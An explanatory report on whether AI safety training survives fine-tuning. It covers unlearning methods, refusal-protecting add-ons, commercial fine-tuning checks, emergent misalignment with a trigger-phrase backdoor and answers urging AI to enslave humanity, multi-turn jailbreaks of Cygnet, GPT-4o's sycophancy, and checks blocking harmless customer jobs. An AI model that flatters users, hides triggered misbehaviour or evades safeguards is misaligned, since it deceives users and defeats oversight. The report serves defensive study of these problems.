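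The further fine-tuning was also mild. It lowered the refusal rate of the original Llama, which had not undergone unlearning, only from 79.6% to 70.7%. Li, Li and colleagues describe the fine-tuning data as part of the forget set in one place and as harmless in another, so it isn't clear whether the test represents customers who fine-tune on harmful data or on harmless data. They counted any reply containing refusal words as a refusal.

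### Erasing features

REPO trains the hidden states of toxic text to resemble those of benign text. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues directly tested whether toxic language comes back by fine-tuning each unlearned model for three passes, either on ten toxic examples from the forget set or on benign examples from the retain set. They used 1,000 benign examples according to the paper's main text and 100 according to its appendix. The table gives average toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of provocative prompts that was not in the training data. Before unlearning, GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513 and Gemma 2B scored 0.486.

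| Method | GPT-2 Medium, unlearned | After 10 toxic examples | After benign examples | Gemma 2B, unlearned | After 10 toxic examples | After benign examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.207 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.216 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.237 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.245 | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.453 |
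| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.314 | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.421 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.362 | 0.356 | 0.579 | 0.344 |

Ten toxic examples undid 29% of REPO's improvement on GPT-2 Medium, compared with 46% for direct preference optimization and 52% for negative preference optimization. On Gemma, they undid about 15% of REPO's improvement and 25% of direct preference optimization's. REPO also had the lowest toxicity scores on prompts like those it was trained on. Its scores rose from 0.116 to 0.169 on GPT-2 Medium and from 0.083 to 0.108 on Gemma.

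The benign examples did little harm to most of the models, but they came from the same collection used for REPO's retain term. A customer's file would be less familiar to the model, and unfamiliar answers seem to do more damage.

Two models, GPT-2 Medium with circuit breakers and Gemma with RMU, ended up more toxic than they had been before unlearning. Recovery of an old ability can't explain all of that, so the models must also have learned something new from the ten examples. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues didn't run the same fine-tuning on a model that had never been toxic, so their figures show which methods did better but not how close any of them came to removal. They also used a single learning rate for each model family, whereas an attacker would try several.

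There is evidence that REPO leaves some of the ability behind. Cancelling the average shift that unlearning had produced in the hidden states, without any fine-tuning, raised toxicity in GPT-2 Medium from 0.206 to 0.308. This was slightly more than ten toxic examples had raised it, though toxicity in Gemma barely changed. Overall, REPO changed the weights more than the two preference methods did, and other researchers have linked larger weight changes to slower relearning. Yet the stored vectors most closely aligned with toxicity still pointed in almost their original directions, much as they do after ordinary preference training. REPO therefore seems to partly suppress toxic features rather than fully erase them.

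### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Lee, Foote and colleagues accept that unlearning may leave the old ability in a model's weights, so they discard those weights and train a new network to imitate the unlearned model's predictions, a method called distillation. They reason that a network that learns only from the unlearned model's outputs will pick up its behaviour but not an ability that the outputs don't reveal.

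The researchers began with their small models that had unlearned Korean, or multiplication and division, by ordinary methods. For each one, they trained a student model from random starting weights to match its next-token probabilities. The students trained on the original pretraining text, which included Korean. This text didn't need filtering because the students imitated the unlearned model's predictions, and that model no longer predicted Korean well. The students were much slower to relearn the missing skills than the models they had imitated.

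The cost is the main obstacle. Each student took as many update steps as the original pretraining, and the unlearned model also had to process all the text. For a commercial chatbot this would mean repeating the most expensive stage of development. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · random noise

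With α near 0, the copy needs little repair but keeps most of its hidden ability, while with α near 1 it is almost a fresh network. At the strongest setting, this method matched the durability of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because only the unlearning step uses them.

A developer who already distils large models into smaller, cheaper ones could unlearn first and get much of the benefit at little extra cost. But distillation removes only what doesn't show in the first model's outputs. If an unlearned chatbot is still abusive in 1% of its replies, a student model that imitates it well will be abusive about as often. The first model must therefore behave well across the whole range of text used for distillation, which is harder to achieve when unlearning contempt than when unlearning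 Korean.

### Leaving the material out

If a model has never read about a subject, it has no hidden knowledge of it that fine-tuning could recover. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what defences added after pretraining could withstand, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. By comparison, fifty documents largely reversed Tian and Zhou's unlearning. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with a search tool might not need to fine-tune them.

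Filtering worked less well for a skill closely tied to a model's ordinary work. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes as open-weight and in the three-trillion-parameter class. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that the safeguards of the earlier Kimi K3 had not stopped it from attempting to develop software exploits in government tests. Moonshot therefore had reason to look beyond refusals, and it removed material related to cyberattacks from the new model's training.

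Moonshot's released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81% of the tasks in the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept most of the skill. DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so a slightly more capable model was available for free.

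Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, which may have learned about hacking from its own training data, so this doesn't fully test filtering from the start. But K3 had scored only 33.3%, so most of the new model's skill appeared during the added training, from which Moonshot had removed the hacking material. The model probably became better at breaking software because it became much better at writing and debugging it. Developers could not prevent this by filtering without giving up the coding ability that customers want.

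Toxicity is also difficult to filter because it appears in many kinds of writing. A laboratory protocol for a dangerous pathogen appears in relatively few documents, and technical vocabulary helps a classifier find them, whereas contempt appears in novels, court reports, football forums and history books. A strict filter would remove much of this writing along with the abuse, and a lenient one would leave plenty of abuse for a model to learn from. A filter based on automatic toxicity scores would also leave some implicit prejudice in the data while removing replies to it.

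A chatbot also needs to recognise abuse to notice a threat, translate an insult accurately for a court or tell a moderator why a joke is racist. Many defences depend on this ability too, since a detector that reads hidden states works only if the model represents toxic and civil text differently. A model can usually decline to discuss a pathogen it knows nothing about, but it might repeat a slur it doesn't recognise. Even perfect filtering would give little protection against a hostile customer, who could supply the missing insults in a short file.

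Developers can therefore gain more by filtering narrow, scarce knowledge than by filtering toxic language. For toxicity, it probably makes more sense to remove the worst material and teach the model how to respond to the rest.

### Protecting refusals around a customer's fine-tuning

A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can restrict what the training changes. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, leave all the model's weights unchanged and train a small add-on that edits its hidden states. Before the customer's training begins, they find a few directions in the original model's hidden states that are associated with refusing. The loss then penalises any edit along those directions:

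loss = L(customer's task) + λ · ‖P · (edited h − original h)‖²

The matrix P picks out the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions. Edits in other directions carry no penalty, so the add-on can still learn the customer's task.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples and then tested it on two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. They compared RefusalGuard with ordinary adapter training, circuit breakers and RepBend, a method that pushes the hidden states of safe and harmful text apart.

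| Method | AdvBench, attack success | JailbreakBench, attack success | School mathematics, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 70.5% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.0% |
| RepBend | 12.0% | 14.5% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.85% | 1.8% | 67.0% |

RefusalGuard was the safest but also had the lowest mathematics score. It reduced task performance less when the customer's data was harmless. After training on medical questions, the model with RefusalGuard had an attack success rate of 4.0% on AdvBench and an accuracy of 77.5% on the medical task, compared with 35.0% and 79.2% with an ordinary adapter. Training on mathematics or general instructions gave similar results.

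An ordinary adapter changes the weights while RefusalGuard edits hidden states, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the penalty. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also isolated that effect by varying λ. Without the penalty, attack success on Llama reached 41%. With λ = 0.1 it was 12%, and usefulness fell by about one percentage point. With λ = 0.5 it was 7%, and usefulness fell by about three points. The 12% is still well above the figures in the main comparison.

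*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) restores refusals after the customer's training has finished. A small side network reads the fine-tuned model's hidden states while the model processes a prompt, and estimates whether the request is harmful. If so, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual, with its weights unchanged.

Training a new side network for every customer would be slow, so a second network generates each one. The generator takes the fine-tuned model's average hidden states on 50 sample prompts from the customer's subject and outputs the weights of a suitable side network in one step. The researchers trained the generator on models fine-tuned on 18 data sets and tested it on models fine-tuned on four others. They repeated this with three different selections of data sets, giving 12 test data sets for each of two base models.

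| Llama-3-8B, average over 12 fine-tuned models | Harmful replies, BeaverTails | Harmful replies, AdvBench | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no defence | 22.4% | 23.3% | 69.3% |
| OneShot | 0.7% | 0.4% | 54.0% |
| HyperSafe | 0.1% | 0.0% | 68.5% |

OneShot repairs a fine-tuned model by training it on a single safety example. This restored the refusals but ruined performance on some of the customers' tasks. Accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 86.6% to 18.8%. Aliev and colleagues also compared HyperSafe with Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose safety classifier from Meta with 12 billion weights. Llama Guard 4 missed 6.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 53.6% of those in BeaverTails. The BeaverTails comparison gives HyperSafe an advantage because its side networks were trained on other examples from that dataset.

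A few of the losses with HyperSafe were larger than the average. Llama's accuracy at sorting news articles, for instance, fell from 94.1% to 90.6%. The researchers didn't test harmless requests that sound alarming, which a prompt classifier is most likely to misjudge. They also tested only models fine-tuned on ordinary data, so the results don't cover a customer who tries to break the defence.

Neither method does much about toxic completions that users didn't ask for. HyperSafe checks the prompt, so a harmless question passes through even if the fine-tuned model answers it with an insult. RefusalGuard protects the directions used for refusing, but a model has no reason to refuse a harmless question. To prevent such insults, a provider would need to check the replies as well, or protect the model's civility the way RefusalGuard protects its refusals.

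### Which kinds of access each defence covers

These methods differ in which people the evidence best shows they work against. Durability matters mainly against customers who fine-tune a model through an API and people who have its weights.

| Approach | Customer who fine-tunes through an API | Person who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and Zhou's rehearsal | Slows recovery from 10–20 harmful documents | Most knowledge returns after 50 documents |
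| Li, Li and colleagues' limited updates | Withstood mild further training | No evidence against prolonged training |
| REPO | Lost part of its effect after ten toxic examples | Cancelling a shift in hidden states undid part of it in one of two models |
| Distillation after unlearning | Should hold if the new network never learned the behaviour | Relearning was slow, in small models |
| Filtered pretraining data | Holds until the customer supplies the missing material | Withstood 300 million tokens on biological weapons |
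| RefusalGuard | Works if the provider controls the training method | No protection, because they can train the model in the ordinary way |
| HyperSafe | Works if the provider runs the side network | No protection, because they can leave the side network out |

A provider that keeps its weights private can use any method in the table. RefusalGuard or HyperSafe would be the easiest to start with, because neither requires retraining the original model, and the provider controls how customers train it and what runs alongside it.

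A developer who publishes the weights gives up that control. Distillation and filtering are the only approaches here with evidence of lasting resistance to someone who can train the model freely, and the developer has to pay for them before release.

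## What commercial fine-tuning services check

A provider that keeps its weights private can decide which training files to accept and which finished models to release. OpenAI and Microsoft check both, and either check can stop a fine-tuning job. Both companies look mainly for openly harmful content, but a file with none can still make a model less safe, so testing the finished model matters more than checking the file.

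### One job, from upload to deployment

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* includes example data that would suit a shop wanting a support chatbot with a dry sense of humour. The data contains ten general-knowledge questions, each with a correct but sarcastic answer. When asked who painted the Mona Lisa, the chatbot credits "some obscure artist named Leonardo da Vinci".

The shop writes its own examples in the same form, one conversation per line, and uploads the file. Microsoft and OpenAI both require at least ten examples and suggest starting with 50. Microsoft says ten are too few to change a model's responses noticeably. That may be true for tone of voice, but ten toxic examples undid part of REPO's effect in two small models.

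Before training starts, Microsoft screens the file for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness, according to its 2025 document *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. If it finds such content above a set level of severity, it stops the job, tells the customer which categories caused the failure and makes no charge. OpenAI screens files too, judging by an error message that a customer posted on its forum in *Fine-tuning blocked*. According to the message, either too many examples broke OpenAI's usage policies, or the file was an attempt to make the model produce output that did. The message didn't identify the examples or the policy.

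If the file passes, training begins. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual way to train an adapter. A layer stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

new weights = W + B · A

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they hold about 131,000 between them, less than 1% as many. The provider's safety training remains in W, but the model computes with W + B · A, and B · A can cancel the effect of that training. Microsoft recommends hundreds or thousands of examples for good results, but Guo and colleagues found that adapters damage refusals more as the amount of data grows.

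Microsoft tests the finished model by simulating a conversation with it and looking for the same four kinds of harm. If too many of the replies are harmful, the customer can't deploy the model and again pays nothing. Microsoft tells the customer which categories were responsible. Microsoft sets the thresholds, and customers can't change them. The only result it keeps is whether the model can be deployed.

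OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, according to its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. The categories include hate, violence, sexual content, propaganda, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. Each has its own pass threshold. If too many replies fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories fell short. The customer can then add training examples for those categories and try again. The guide also advises customers to run their own tests.

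Ordinary insults don't seem to fit any of the 13 categories. OpenAI defines hate as content directed at people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability. It classes hateful remarks about other groups, such as chess players, as harassment, but the list's only harassment category covers content that also involves violence or serious harm. If the shop's chatbot went from sarcasm to calling customers idiots, it could apparently pass every test. None of Microsoft's four categories clearly covers a nonviolent crime such as forging a parking permit.

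A model can also pass and still give some harmful replies. OpenAI and Microsoft don't state their thresholds in these documents, but suppose a hypothetical provider tests 100 replies in one category and blocks any model with more than five failures. A model that fails 3% of the time would pass about 92% of such tests. One that fails 5% of the time would pass about 62%, so the same model might pass one week and fail the next.

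Customers also choose how many times the model goes through their data, and both services let them use the versions saved after each of the last three passes. These versions can differ in safety. When a customer pauses a job, Microsoft evaluates the model as it stands at that point before it can be deployed. OpenAI's guide mentions an evaluation only after a job is complete, so it is unclear whether OpenAI tests the earlier versions separately.

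At Microsoft, someone with the owner role has to approve deployment, but customers can also have OpenAI models deployed automatically once training succeeds. Microsoft's safety test may then be the only one anybody runs. Microsoft also tells customers to give the deployed chatbot the same system message, or standing instructions, that they used in training, because it may perform differently with another. A safety test that leaves out the customer's system message could therefore miss how the chatbot will behave once deployed.

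Once the model is in service, Microsoft's content filters check its inputs and outputs, although some customers are allowed to adjust them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) said the company would keep running automated safety tests on customers' models and monitor how they were used. This could catch problems that appear only with real users, though it is hard to judge how well it works without published results.

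### Why a clean file is not enough

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave early evidence that harmless training can make a commercial model less safe. They used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, collections of ordinary instructions that later studies also used. The model gave harmful answers to about 5% of their harmful test requests before fine-tuning, and to about a third after one pass through either collection.

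The researchers' 2024 Stanford HAI policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, reports a similar effect from training on image data sets and concludes that customers may weaken a model's safety unintentionally. The result is old and doesn't hold for every model. GPT-4o mini became slightly safer on average when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through the same service.

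A file check normally looks for harmful content in the examples, but the damage to a model's safety depends on how the whole file changes its weights, which also depends on the model and the training settings. Guo and colleagues chose harmless examples to conflict as little as possible with safety, but training on them still badly weakened Llama's refusals. Screening can still stop a customer from training on openly harmful examples, and it takes few resources because it happens before training.

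### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on data with a narrow fault can also make a model misbehave on subjects the data don't cover. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They call an answer misaligned if it shows harmful or hostile aims. They fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's API for one pass over 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asks for help with code, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

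The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the answers. On eight questions selected for the main test, about 20% of the answers were misaligned. Some gave dangerous advice to a user who had only said they were bored, and others said AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, which better indicates how often the problem would appear outside a test designed to find it.

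Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The code was equally flawed whether or not the user had asked for it, so the difference must come from what the request implies about the assistant, which is helping a student in one case and deceiving a user in the other. A scanner that looks for faulty code would reject both files, and one that looks for hate or violence would accept both.

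The model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, unlike models that researchers had fine-tuned to comply with them. A safety test of only harmful requests could therefore miss the problem. RefusalGuard and HyperSafe would probably not prevent it, because the users' questions were harmless.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. The model often gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present but almost never without it. A provider that tests a customer's model with its own prompts could easily miss this behaviour, which is another reason to include the customer's system message in its tests.

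OpenAI's follow-up study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), looked for the cause inside the model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state down into many features, each of which tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text. They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning. One feature that had become more active responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced them.

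The original GPT-4o could thus already play such a character, and training on the insecure code made the character more likely to appear. This fits the earlier finding that preference training makes toxic features less active without deleting them. It also explains how 6,000 programming examples could affect answers about boredom.

The researchers continued fine-tuning the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to zero after 30 updates on a total of 120 examples, a fiftieth of the number that had caused the misalignment. A small amount of good data on an unrelated subject could also reverse the misalignment.

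A provider could add a short corrective run to every job, which would take little computing. But a score of zero on a set of test questions doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to play the character, and the speed of the correction suggests that the training only changed which character the model plays by default. Training on the next customer file might change it back. The corrective run could also undo what the customer paid for. For example, a security firm may want a model that writes flawed code for its trainees to find, and training on 120 examples of secure code would work against that.

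### When the checks reject harmless work

Azure rejected a customer's fine-tuning job because it classed 70 examples in the validation file, which is used to check progress during training, as violent. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on a Microsoft forum, Ayala (2025) explained that the organisation needed the examples because it was building a classifier. Microsoft had already allowed the organisation to change the content filters on its deployed models, but that approval didn't cover the training checks. Ayala asked whether anything could be done, and the page shows no answer.

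A classifier of violent text takes that text as input and outputs a label, so training it doesn't necessarily teach the model to write anything violent. A check that counted only the text the model is supposed to produce would accept its training file. Microsoft also recommends fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini for content moderation, among other uses.

Strict file checks could prevent a customer from making a model unlearn abuse. Microsoft offers direct preference optimization for several models and suggests using it to improve safety. A customer could pair insulting replies, marked as rejected, with polite ones to make the insults less likely. But the training file would have to contain the insults. If the file check treats rejected replies like any other text, the worst insults, which the customer most wants to remove, are the most likely to get the file blocked.

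On OpenAI's forum, the customer whose file was blocked wrote that the company's public moderation model had flagged none of the examples, even at a cut-off of 0.001. The same file had worked for GPT-3.5 but failed for all the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models the customer tried. In another post in the thread, a user complained of spending time and money on a data set that was blocked a month later. OpenAI evidently checks files by a different standard from its public moderation tool, so customers can't reliably test a file in advance.

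*Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* describes another customer's model, which failed OpenAI's safety tests after training. The training data paired questions about data analysis with plans for answering them. A model trained on an earlier version of the data had passed the tests. The customer trained GPT-4.1 mini on that version again, with the same settings and random seed, but the new model failed. A reply in the thread reported that OpenAI had released an update to stop this happening again. It advised waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job, but didn't explain the cause.

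Nobody else in the threads had seen the files behind these complaints, and satisfied customers have little reason to post. Harmless jobs can probably fail, but we can't tell how often from these complaints. A provider could settle this by publishing how many rejected jobs it later accepts on review and how many released models it later withdraws. Without both numbers, an outsider can't tell whether the thresholds are too strict or too lenient.

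### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is closing the service these customers used. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and on 2 July it also shut out existing customers that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The rest can create new jobs until 6 January 2027.

A fine-tuned model stops working when its base model is shut down, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down on 14 January 2027. A customer who trains one of these models on the last possible day will have about a week to use it. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using their models after a shutdown.

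*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained the shutdown in an email to developers. The company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones, that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that it was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning. The passages Sawers quotes don't mention safety. A customer posting in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* suspected that the company wanted to save money, but offered no evidence.

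Some customers don't accept prompting as a substitute for fine-tuning. One who uses a tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters writes in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* that prompts and retrieved documents aren't enough for a consistent personality. The shop with the sarcastic chatbot might have the same objection. OpenAI's argument is more convincing for formats and instructions than for style, which is harder to specify in words.

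Closing the fine-tuning service will stop ordinary customers from using it to weaken OpenAI's safety training. It will also deprive outside researchers of a convenient way to study the problem on a leading company's models. Betley and colleagues, for example, found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o through the same service that any paying customer could use.

### What customers can still fine-tune

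Microsoft offers fine-tuning of several OpenAI models for longer than OpenAI does. The table combines OpenAI's schedule with dates davevoutila gave in February 2026 for the GPT-4o models and dates Microsoft listed in June for the GPT-4.1 models.

| Base model | OpenAI: last new jobs | OpenAI: tuned models stop | Microsoft: training ends | Microsoft: tuned models stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 6 January 2027 | 14 January 2027 | No earlier than the end of September 2026 | 31 March 2027 |
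| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 6 January 2027 | 14 January 2027 | No earlier than 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |

A tuned GPT-4.1 can stay in service nine months longer at Microsoft than at OpenAI. In May 2026 Microsoft also offered fine-tuning of the reasoning model o4-mini, and of GPT-5 to a restricted group of customers. All of these are well behind the best current models. The evidence on fine-tuned GPT-4o therefore remains relevant to products that companies still run, but may be a poor guide to how the newest models would respond to the same training.

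Microsoft's service also includes open-weight models, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The 2025 safety page lists only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, so it is unclear from that page whether Microsoft applies the same checks to the open-weight models. Customers who want more control can rent virtual machines from Microsoft and choose from a wider range of models, but not OpenAI's commercial ones.

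According to Sawers, Google still offered managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models in May 2026, and Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude. A business that loses access at OpenAI can move its training file to a competitor, whose checks may differ. The business would have to test the new model from the beginning, because the same data can affect two models quite differently.

A shop can also download an open-weight model and train an adapter on its own computers. No provider then screens the training file or tests the resulting model, so the shop would have to find out for itself whether its chatbot had become abusive.

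## Evidence from chatbots in public use

If a public chatbot never insults anyone, the cause may be its weights, its system prompt or the filters around it. Providers know which safeguards they use and describe some of them in published safety documents.

### What providers disclose

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) doesn't mention unlearning. Gemma 4 is a family of open-weight models, which anyone can run without filters, so its safety depends heavily on training. Google DeepMind filtered the pretraining data to reduce the risk of unsafe text and removed toxic or unsafe answers from the post-training examples. It also used "train-time mitigations" to align the models with its policies, but the report doesn't describe them. They could include preference training, which can make harmful answers extremely unlikely, so Gemma 4 may have undergone a form of unlearning.

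Google DeepMind tested the models without filters. It reports few policy violations at any model size, improvements over earlier Gemma models in every content category, and few unjustified refusals, but it gives no rates. It invites developers to customise the models but reports no test of whether violations return after fine-tuning. Its policies cover hate speech and harassment, but their examples are dehumanising protected groups and encouraging violence, so it is unclear whether a plain insult would count as a violation.

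Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that the startup Abliteration is commercialising a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. People who want such a model may therefore not need to alter one themselves.

Removing bad examples from the post-training data may also achieve less than expected. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini post-trained only on example answers. They traced two of the traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the "teacher" model that wrote the examples. For some small sets of prompts, using a different teacher's answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. The new answers may have taught the model something better to do, while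 deletion put nothing in place of the old answers.

Engels and Nanda's results show that a filter can remove the obvious cases of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the remaining examples pass a trait on. Negative emotion, the third trait and the closest to toxic language, depended less on the teacher, so the results don't show that a chatbot would inherit a teacher's contempt through polite examples.

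The safety overview that opens OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits new "robustness" training for the model's resistance to jailbreaks and doesn't mention unlearning. Attack programs generated some of the training data, so the approach resembles Jailbreak Path Unlearning. But OpenAI's tests avoid a weakness of that study, because half the prompts in each fixed test came from an attack program that had not contributed to the training.

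OpenAI also used attack programs that adapt to Astra's replies over several turns. Astra passes only if it withstands every one of a given number of attempts, which is much stricter than taking an average. It did better than earlier models on this measure too. These tests ran without the filters that protect the model in public use.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap may reflect how the company chose the prompts. According to the system card, attack programs wrote the prompts in the fixed tests to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly.

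OpenAI also uses safety classifiers alongside the model. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of hacking. These are similar to the detector in the circuit breakers paper.

The card's opening overview gives less attention to ordinary abuse than to hacking. One test used harmful requests that combined text and images. Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in the test's hate category, but OpenAI does not consider the difference statistically significant.

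### Why a provider might keep the ability

According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic sells one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. If Anthropic removed the relevant knowledge from the shared weights, the approved organisations would lose it too.

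OpenAI has a related reason to prefer suppression. It trained Astra so that the company can make the model's refusals more cautious for users it has flagged as high risk. This works only if the model can still do the same tasks for everyone else.

Filters, too, can block harmless requests. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, and it expected the model's classifiers to keep blocking some of these requests. They made fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those of another model, Opus 5. Users experience this much like over-refusal, but the provider can adjust a filter without retraining the model.

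Filters do not make a model impossible to misuse either. Anthropic considered Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult to break, though not impossible. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a team at the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke every model it tested. This took hours for models whose companies had invested heavily in safeguards and minutes for the others.

Anthropic has also studied what it calls modular pretraining, in which a model learns dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmless and harmful applications) in separate parts of the network. The provider can then switch those parts on or off. If the separation held, the provider could give approved laboratories access to the knowledge while withholding it from the public. Separating virology seems easier than separating contempt, which a model picks up from almost every kind of writing.

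Meta's Llama Guard 4, which Aliev and colleagues compared with HyperSafe, is another safeguard outside the model. It is a classifier that developers can run alongside a chatbot to check prompts and replies.

### Cygnet, a product with circuit breakers

Cygnet, from the security company Gray Swan AI, is the closest thing to unlearning in a commercial chatbot. The company built it from Llama-3-8B by combining circuit breakers, which disrupt the hidden states that lead to harmful answers, with other ways of controlling hidden states. In the 2024 circuit breakers paper, its developers reported that Cygnet produced harmful output almost a hundred times less often than the original model under attacks it had not been trained on, and that its general ability had improved.

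In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, had experienced testers hold multi-turn conversations with models protected by four defences, including Cygnet. The testers obtained harmful answers to more than 70% of the HarmBench requests. Automated single-prompt attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time against some of the same defences.

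The two kinds of result are compatible because a fixed attack program makes one sort of attempt, while a person can notice what nearly worked and try something else. Even an adaptive program may be a weak substitute for a person. Lu, Liu and colleagues tested circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B with an automated multi-turn attack, which succeeded only 16.5% of the time.

The 70% is the share of requests for which skilled people trying to break the model eventually succeeded, so it also doesn't mean that ordinary users would often see harmful answers. HarmBench doesn't measure accidental failures, such as insulting someone who has asked for help with a letter.

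Cygnet is weak evidence about unlearning in particular, because it combines several methods and Gray Swan has not published its weights. Outsiders couldn't remove one method to see how much protection it provided, or fine-tune the model to see how quickly harmful answers returned.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Flattery is an unwanted behaviour, though not toxic in the sense of abusive language. OpenAI had tried to limit it, but it came back in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

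OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, and according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like replies that agree with them. OpenAI thought that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI first edited ChatGPT's system prompt, its standing instructions, late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

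The restraint on flattery was therefore mainly in the weights, and it depended on a balance between rewards, which further training could upset. OpenAI had not trained the new version to flatter. A customer who fine-tunes a chatbot on replies that shoppers rated highly might upset the balance in the same way and make the chatbot flatter users.

Restoring an earlier model is more reliable than unlearning in one respect, because it discards the weights that the faulty training produced and nobody has to check whether that training left traces. However, it also discards any improvements from the update, and the restored model still flatters users as much as it did before the update. A company that has published the faulty model's weights can't undo the release this way, because other people already have copies.

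Later tests found that GPT-4o still flattered users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it compared the two models on prompts designed to provoke flattery. The most recent GPT-4o gave sycophantic replies 14.5% of the time, and GPT-5 did so less than 6% of the time. Because the prompts were deliberately difficult, neither figure estimates how often ordinary users would encounter flattery. The results also don't show how much flattery the rollback removed, because there is no score for the April update on the same prompts.

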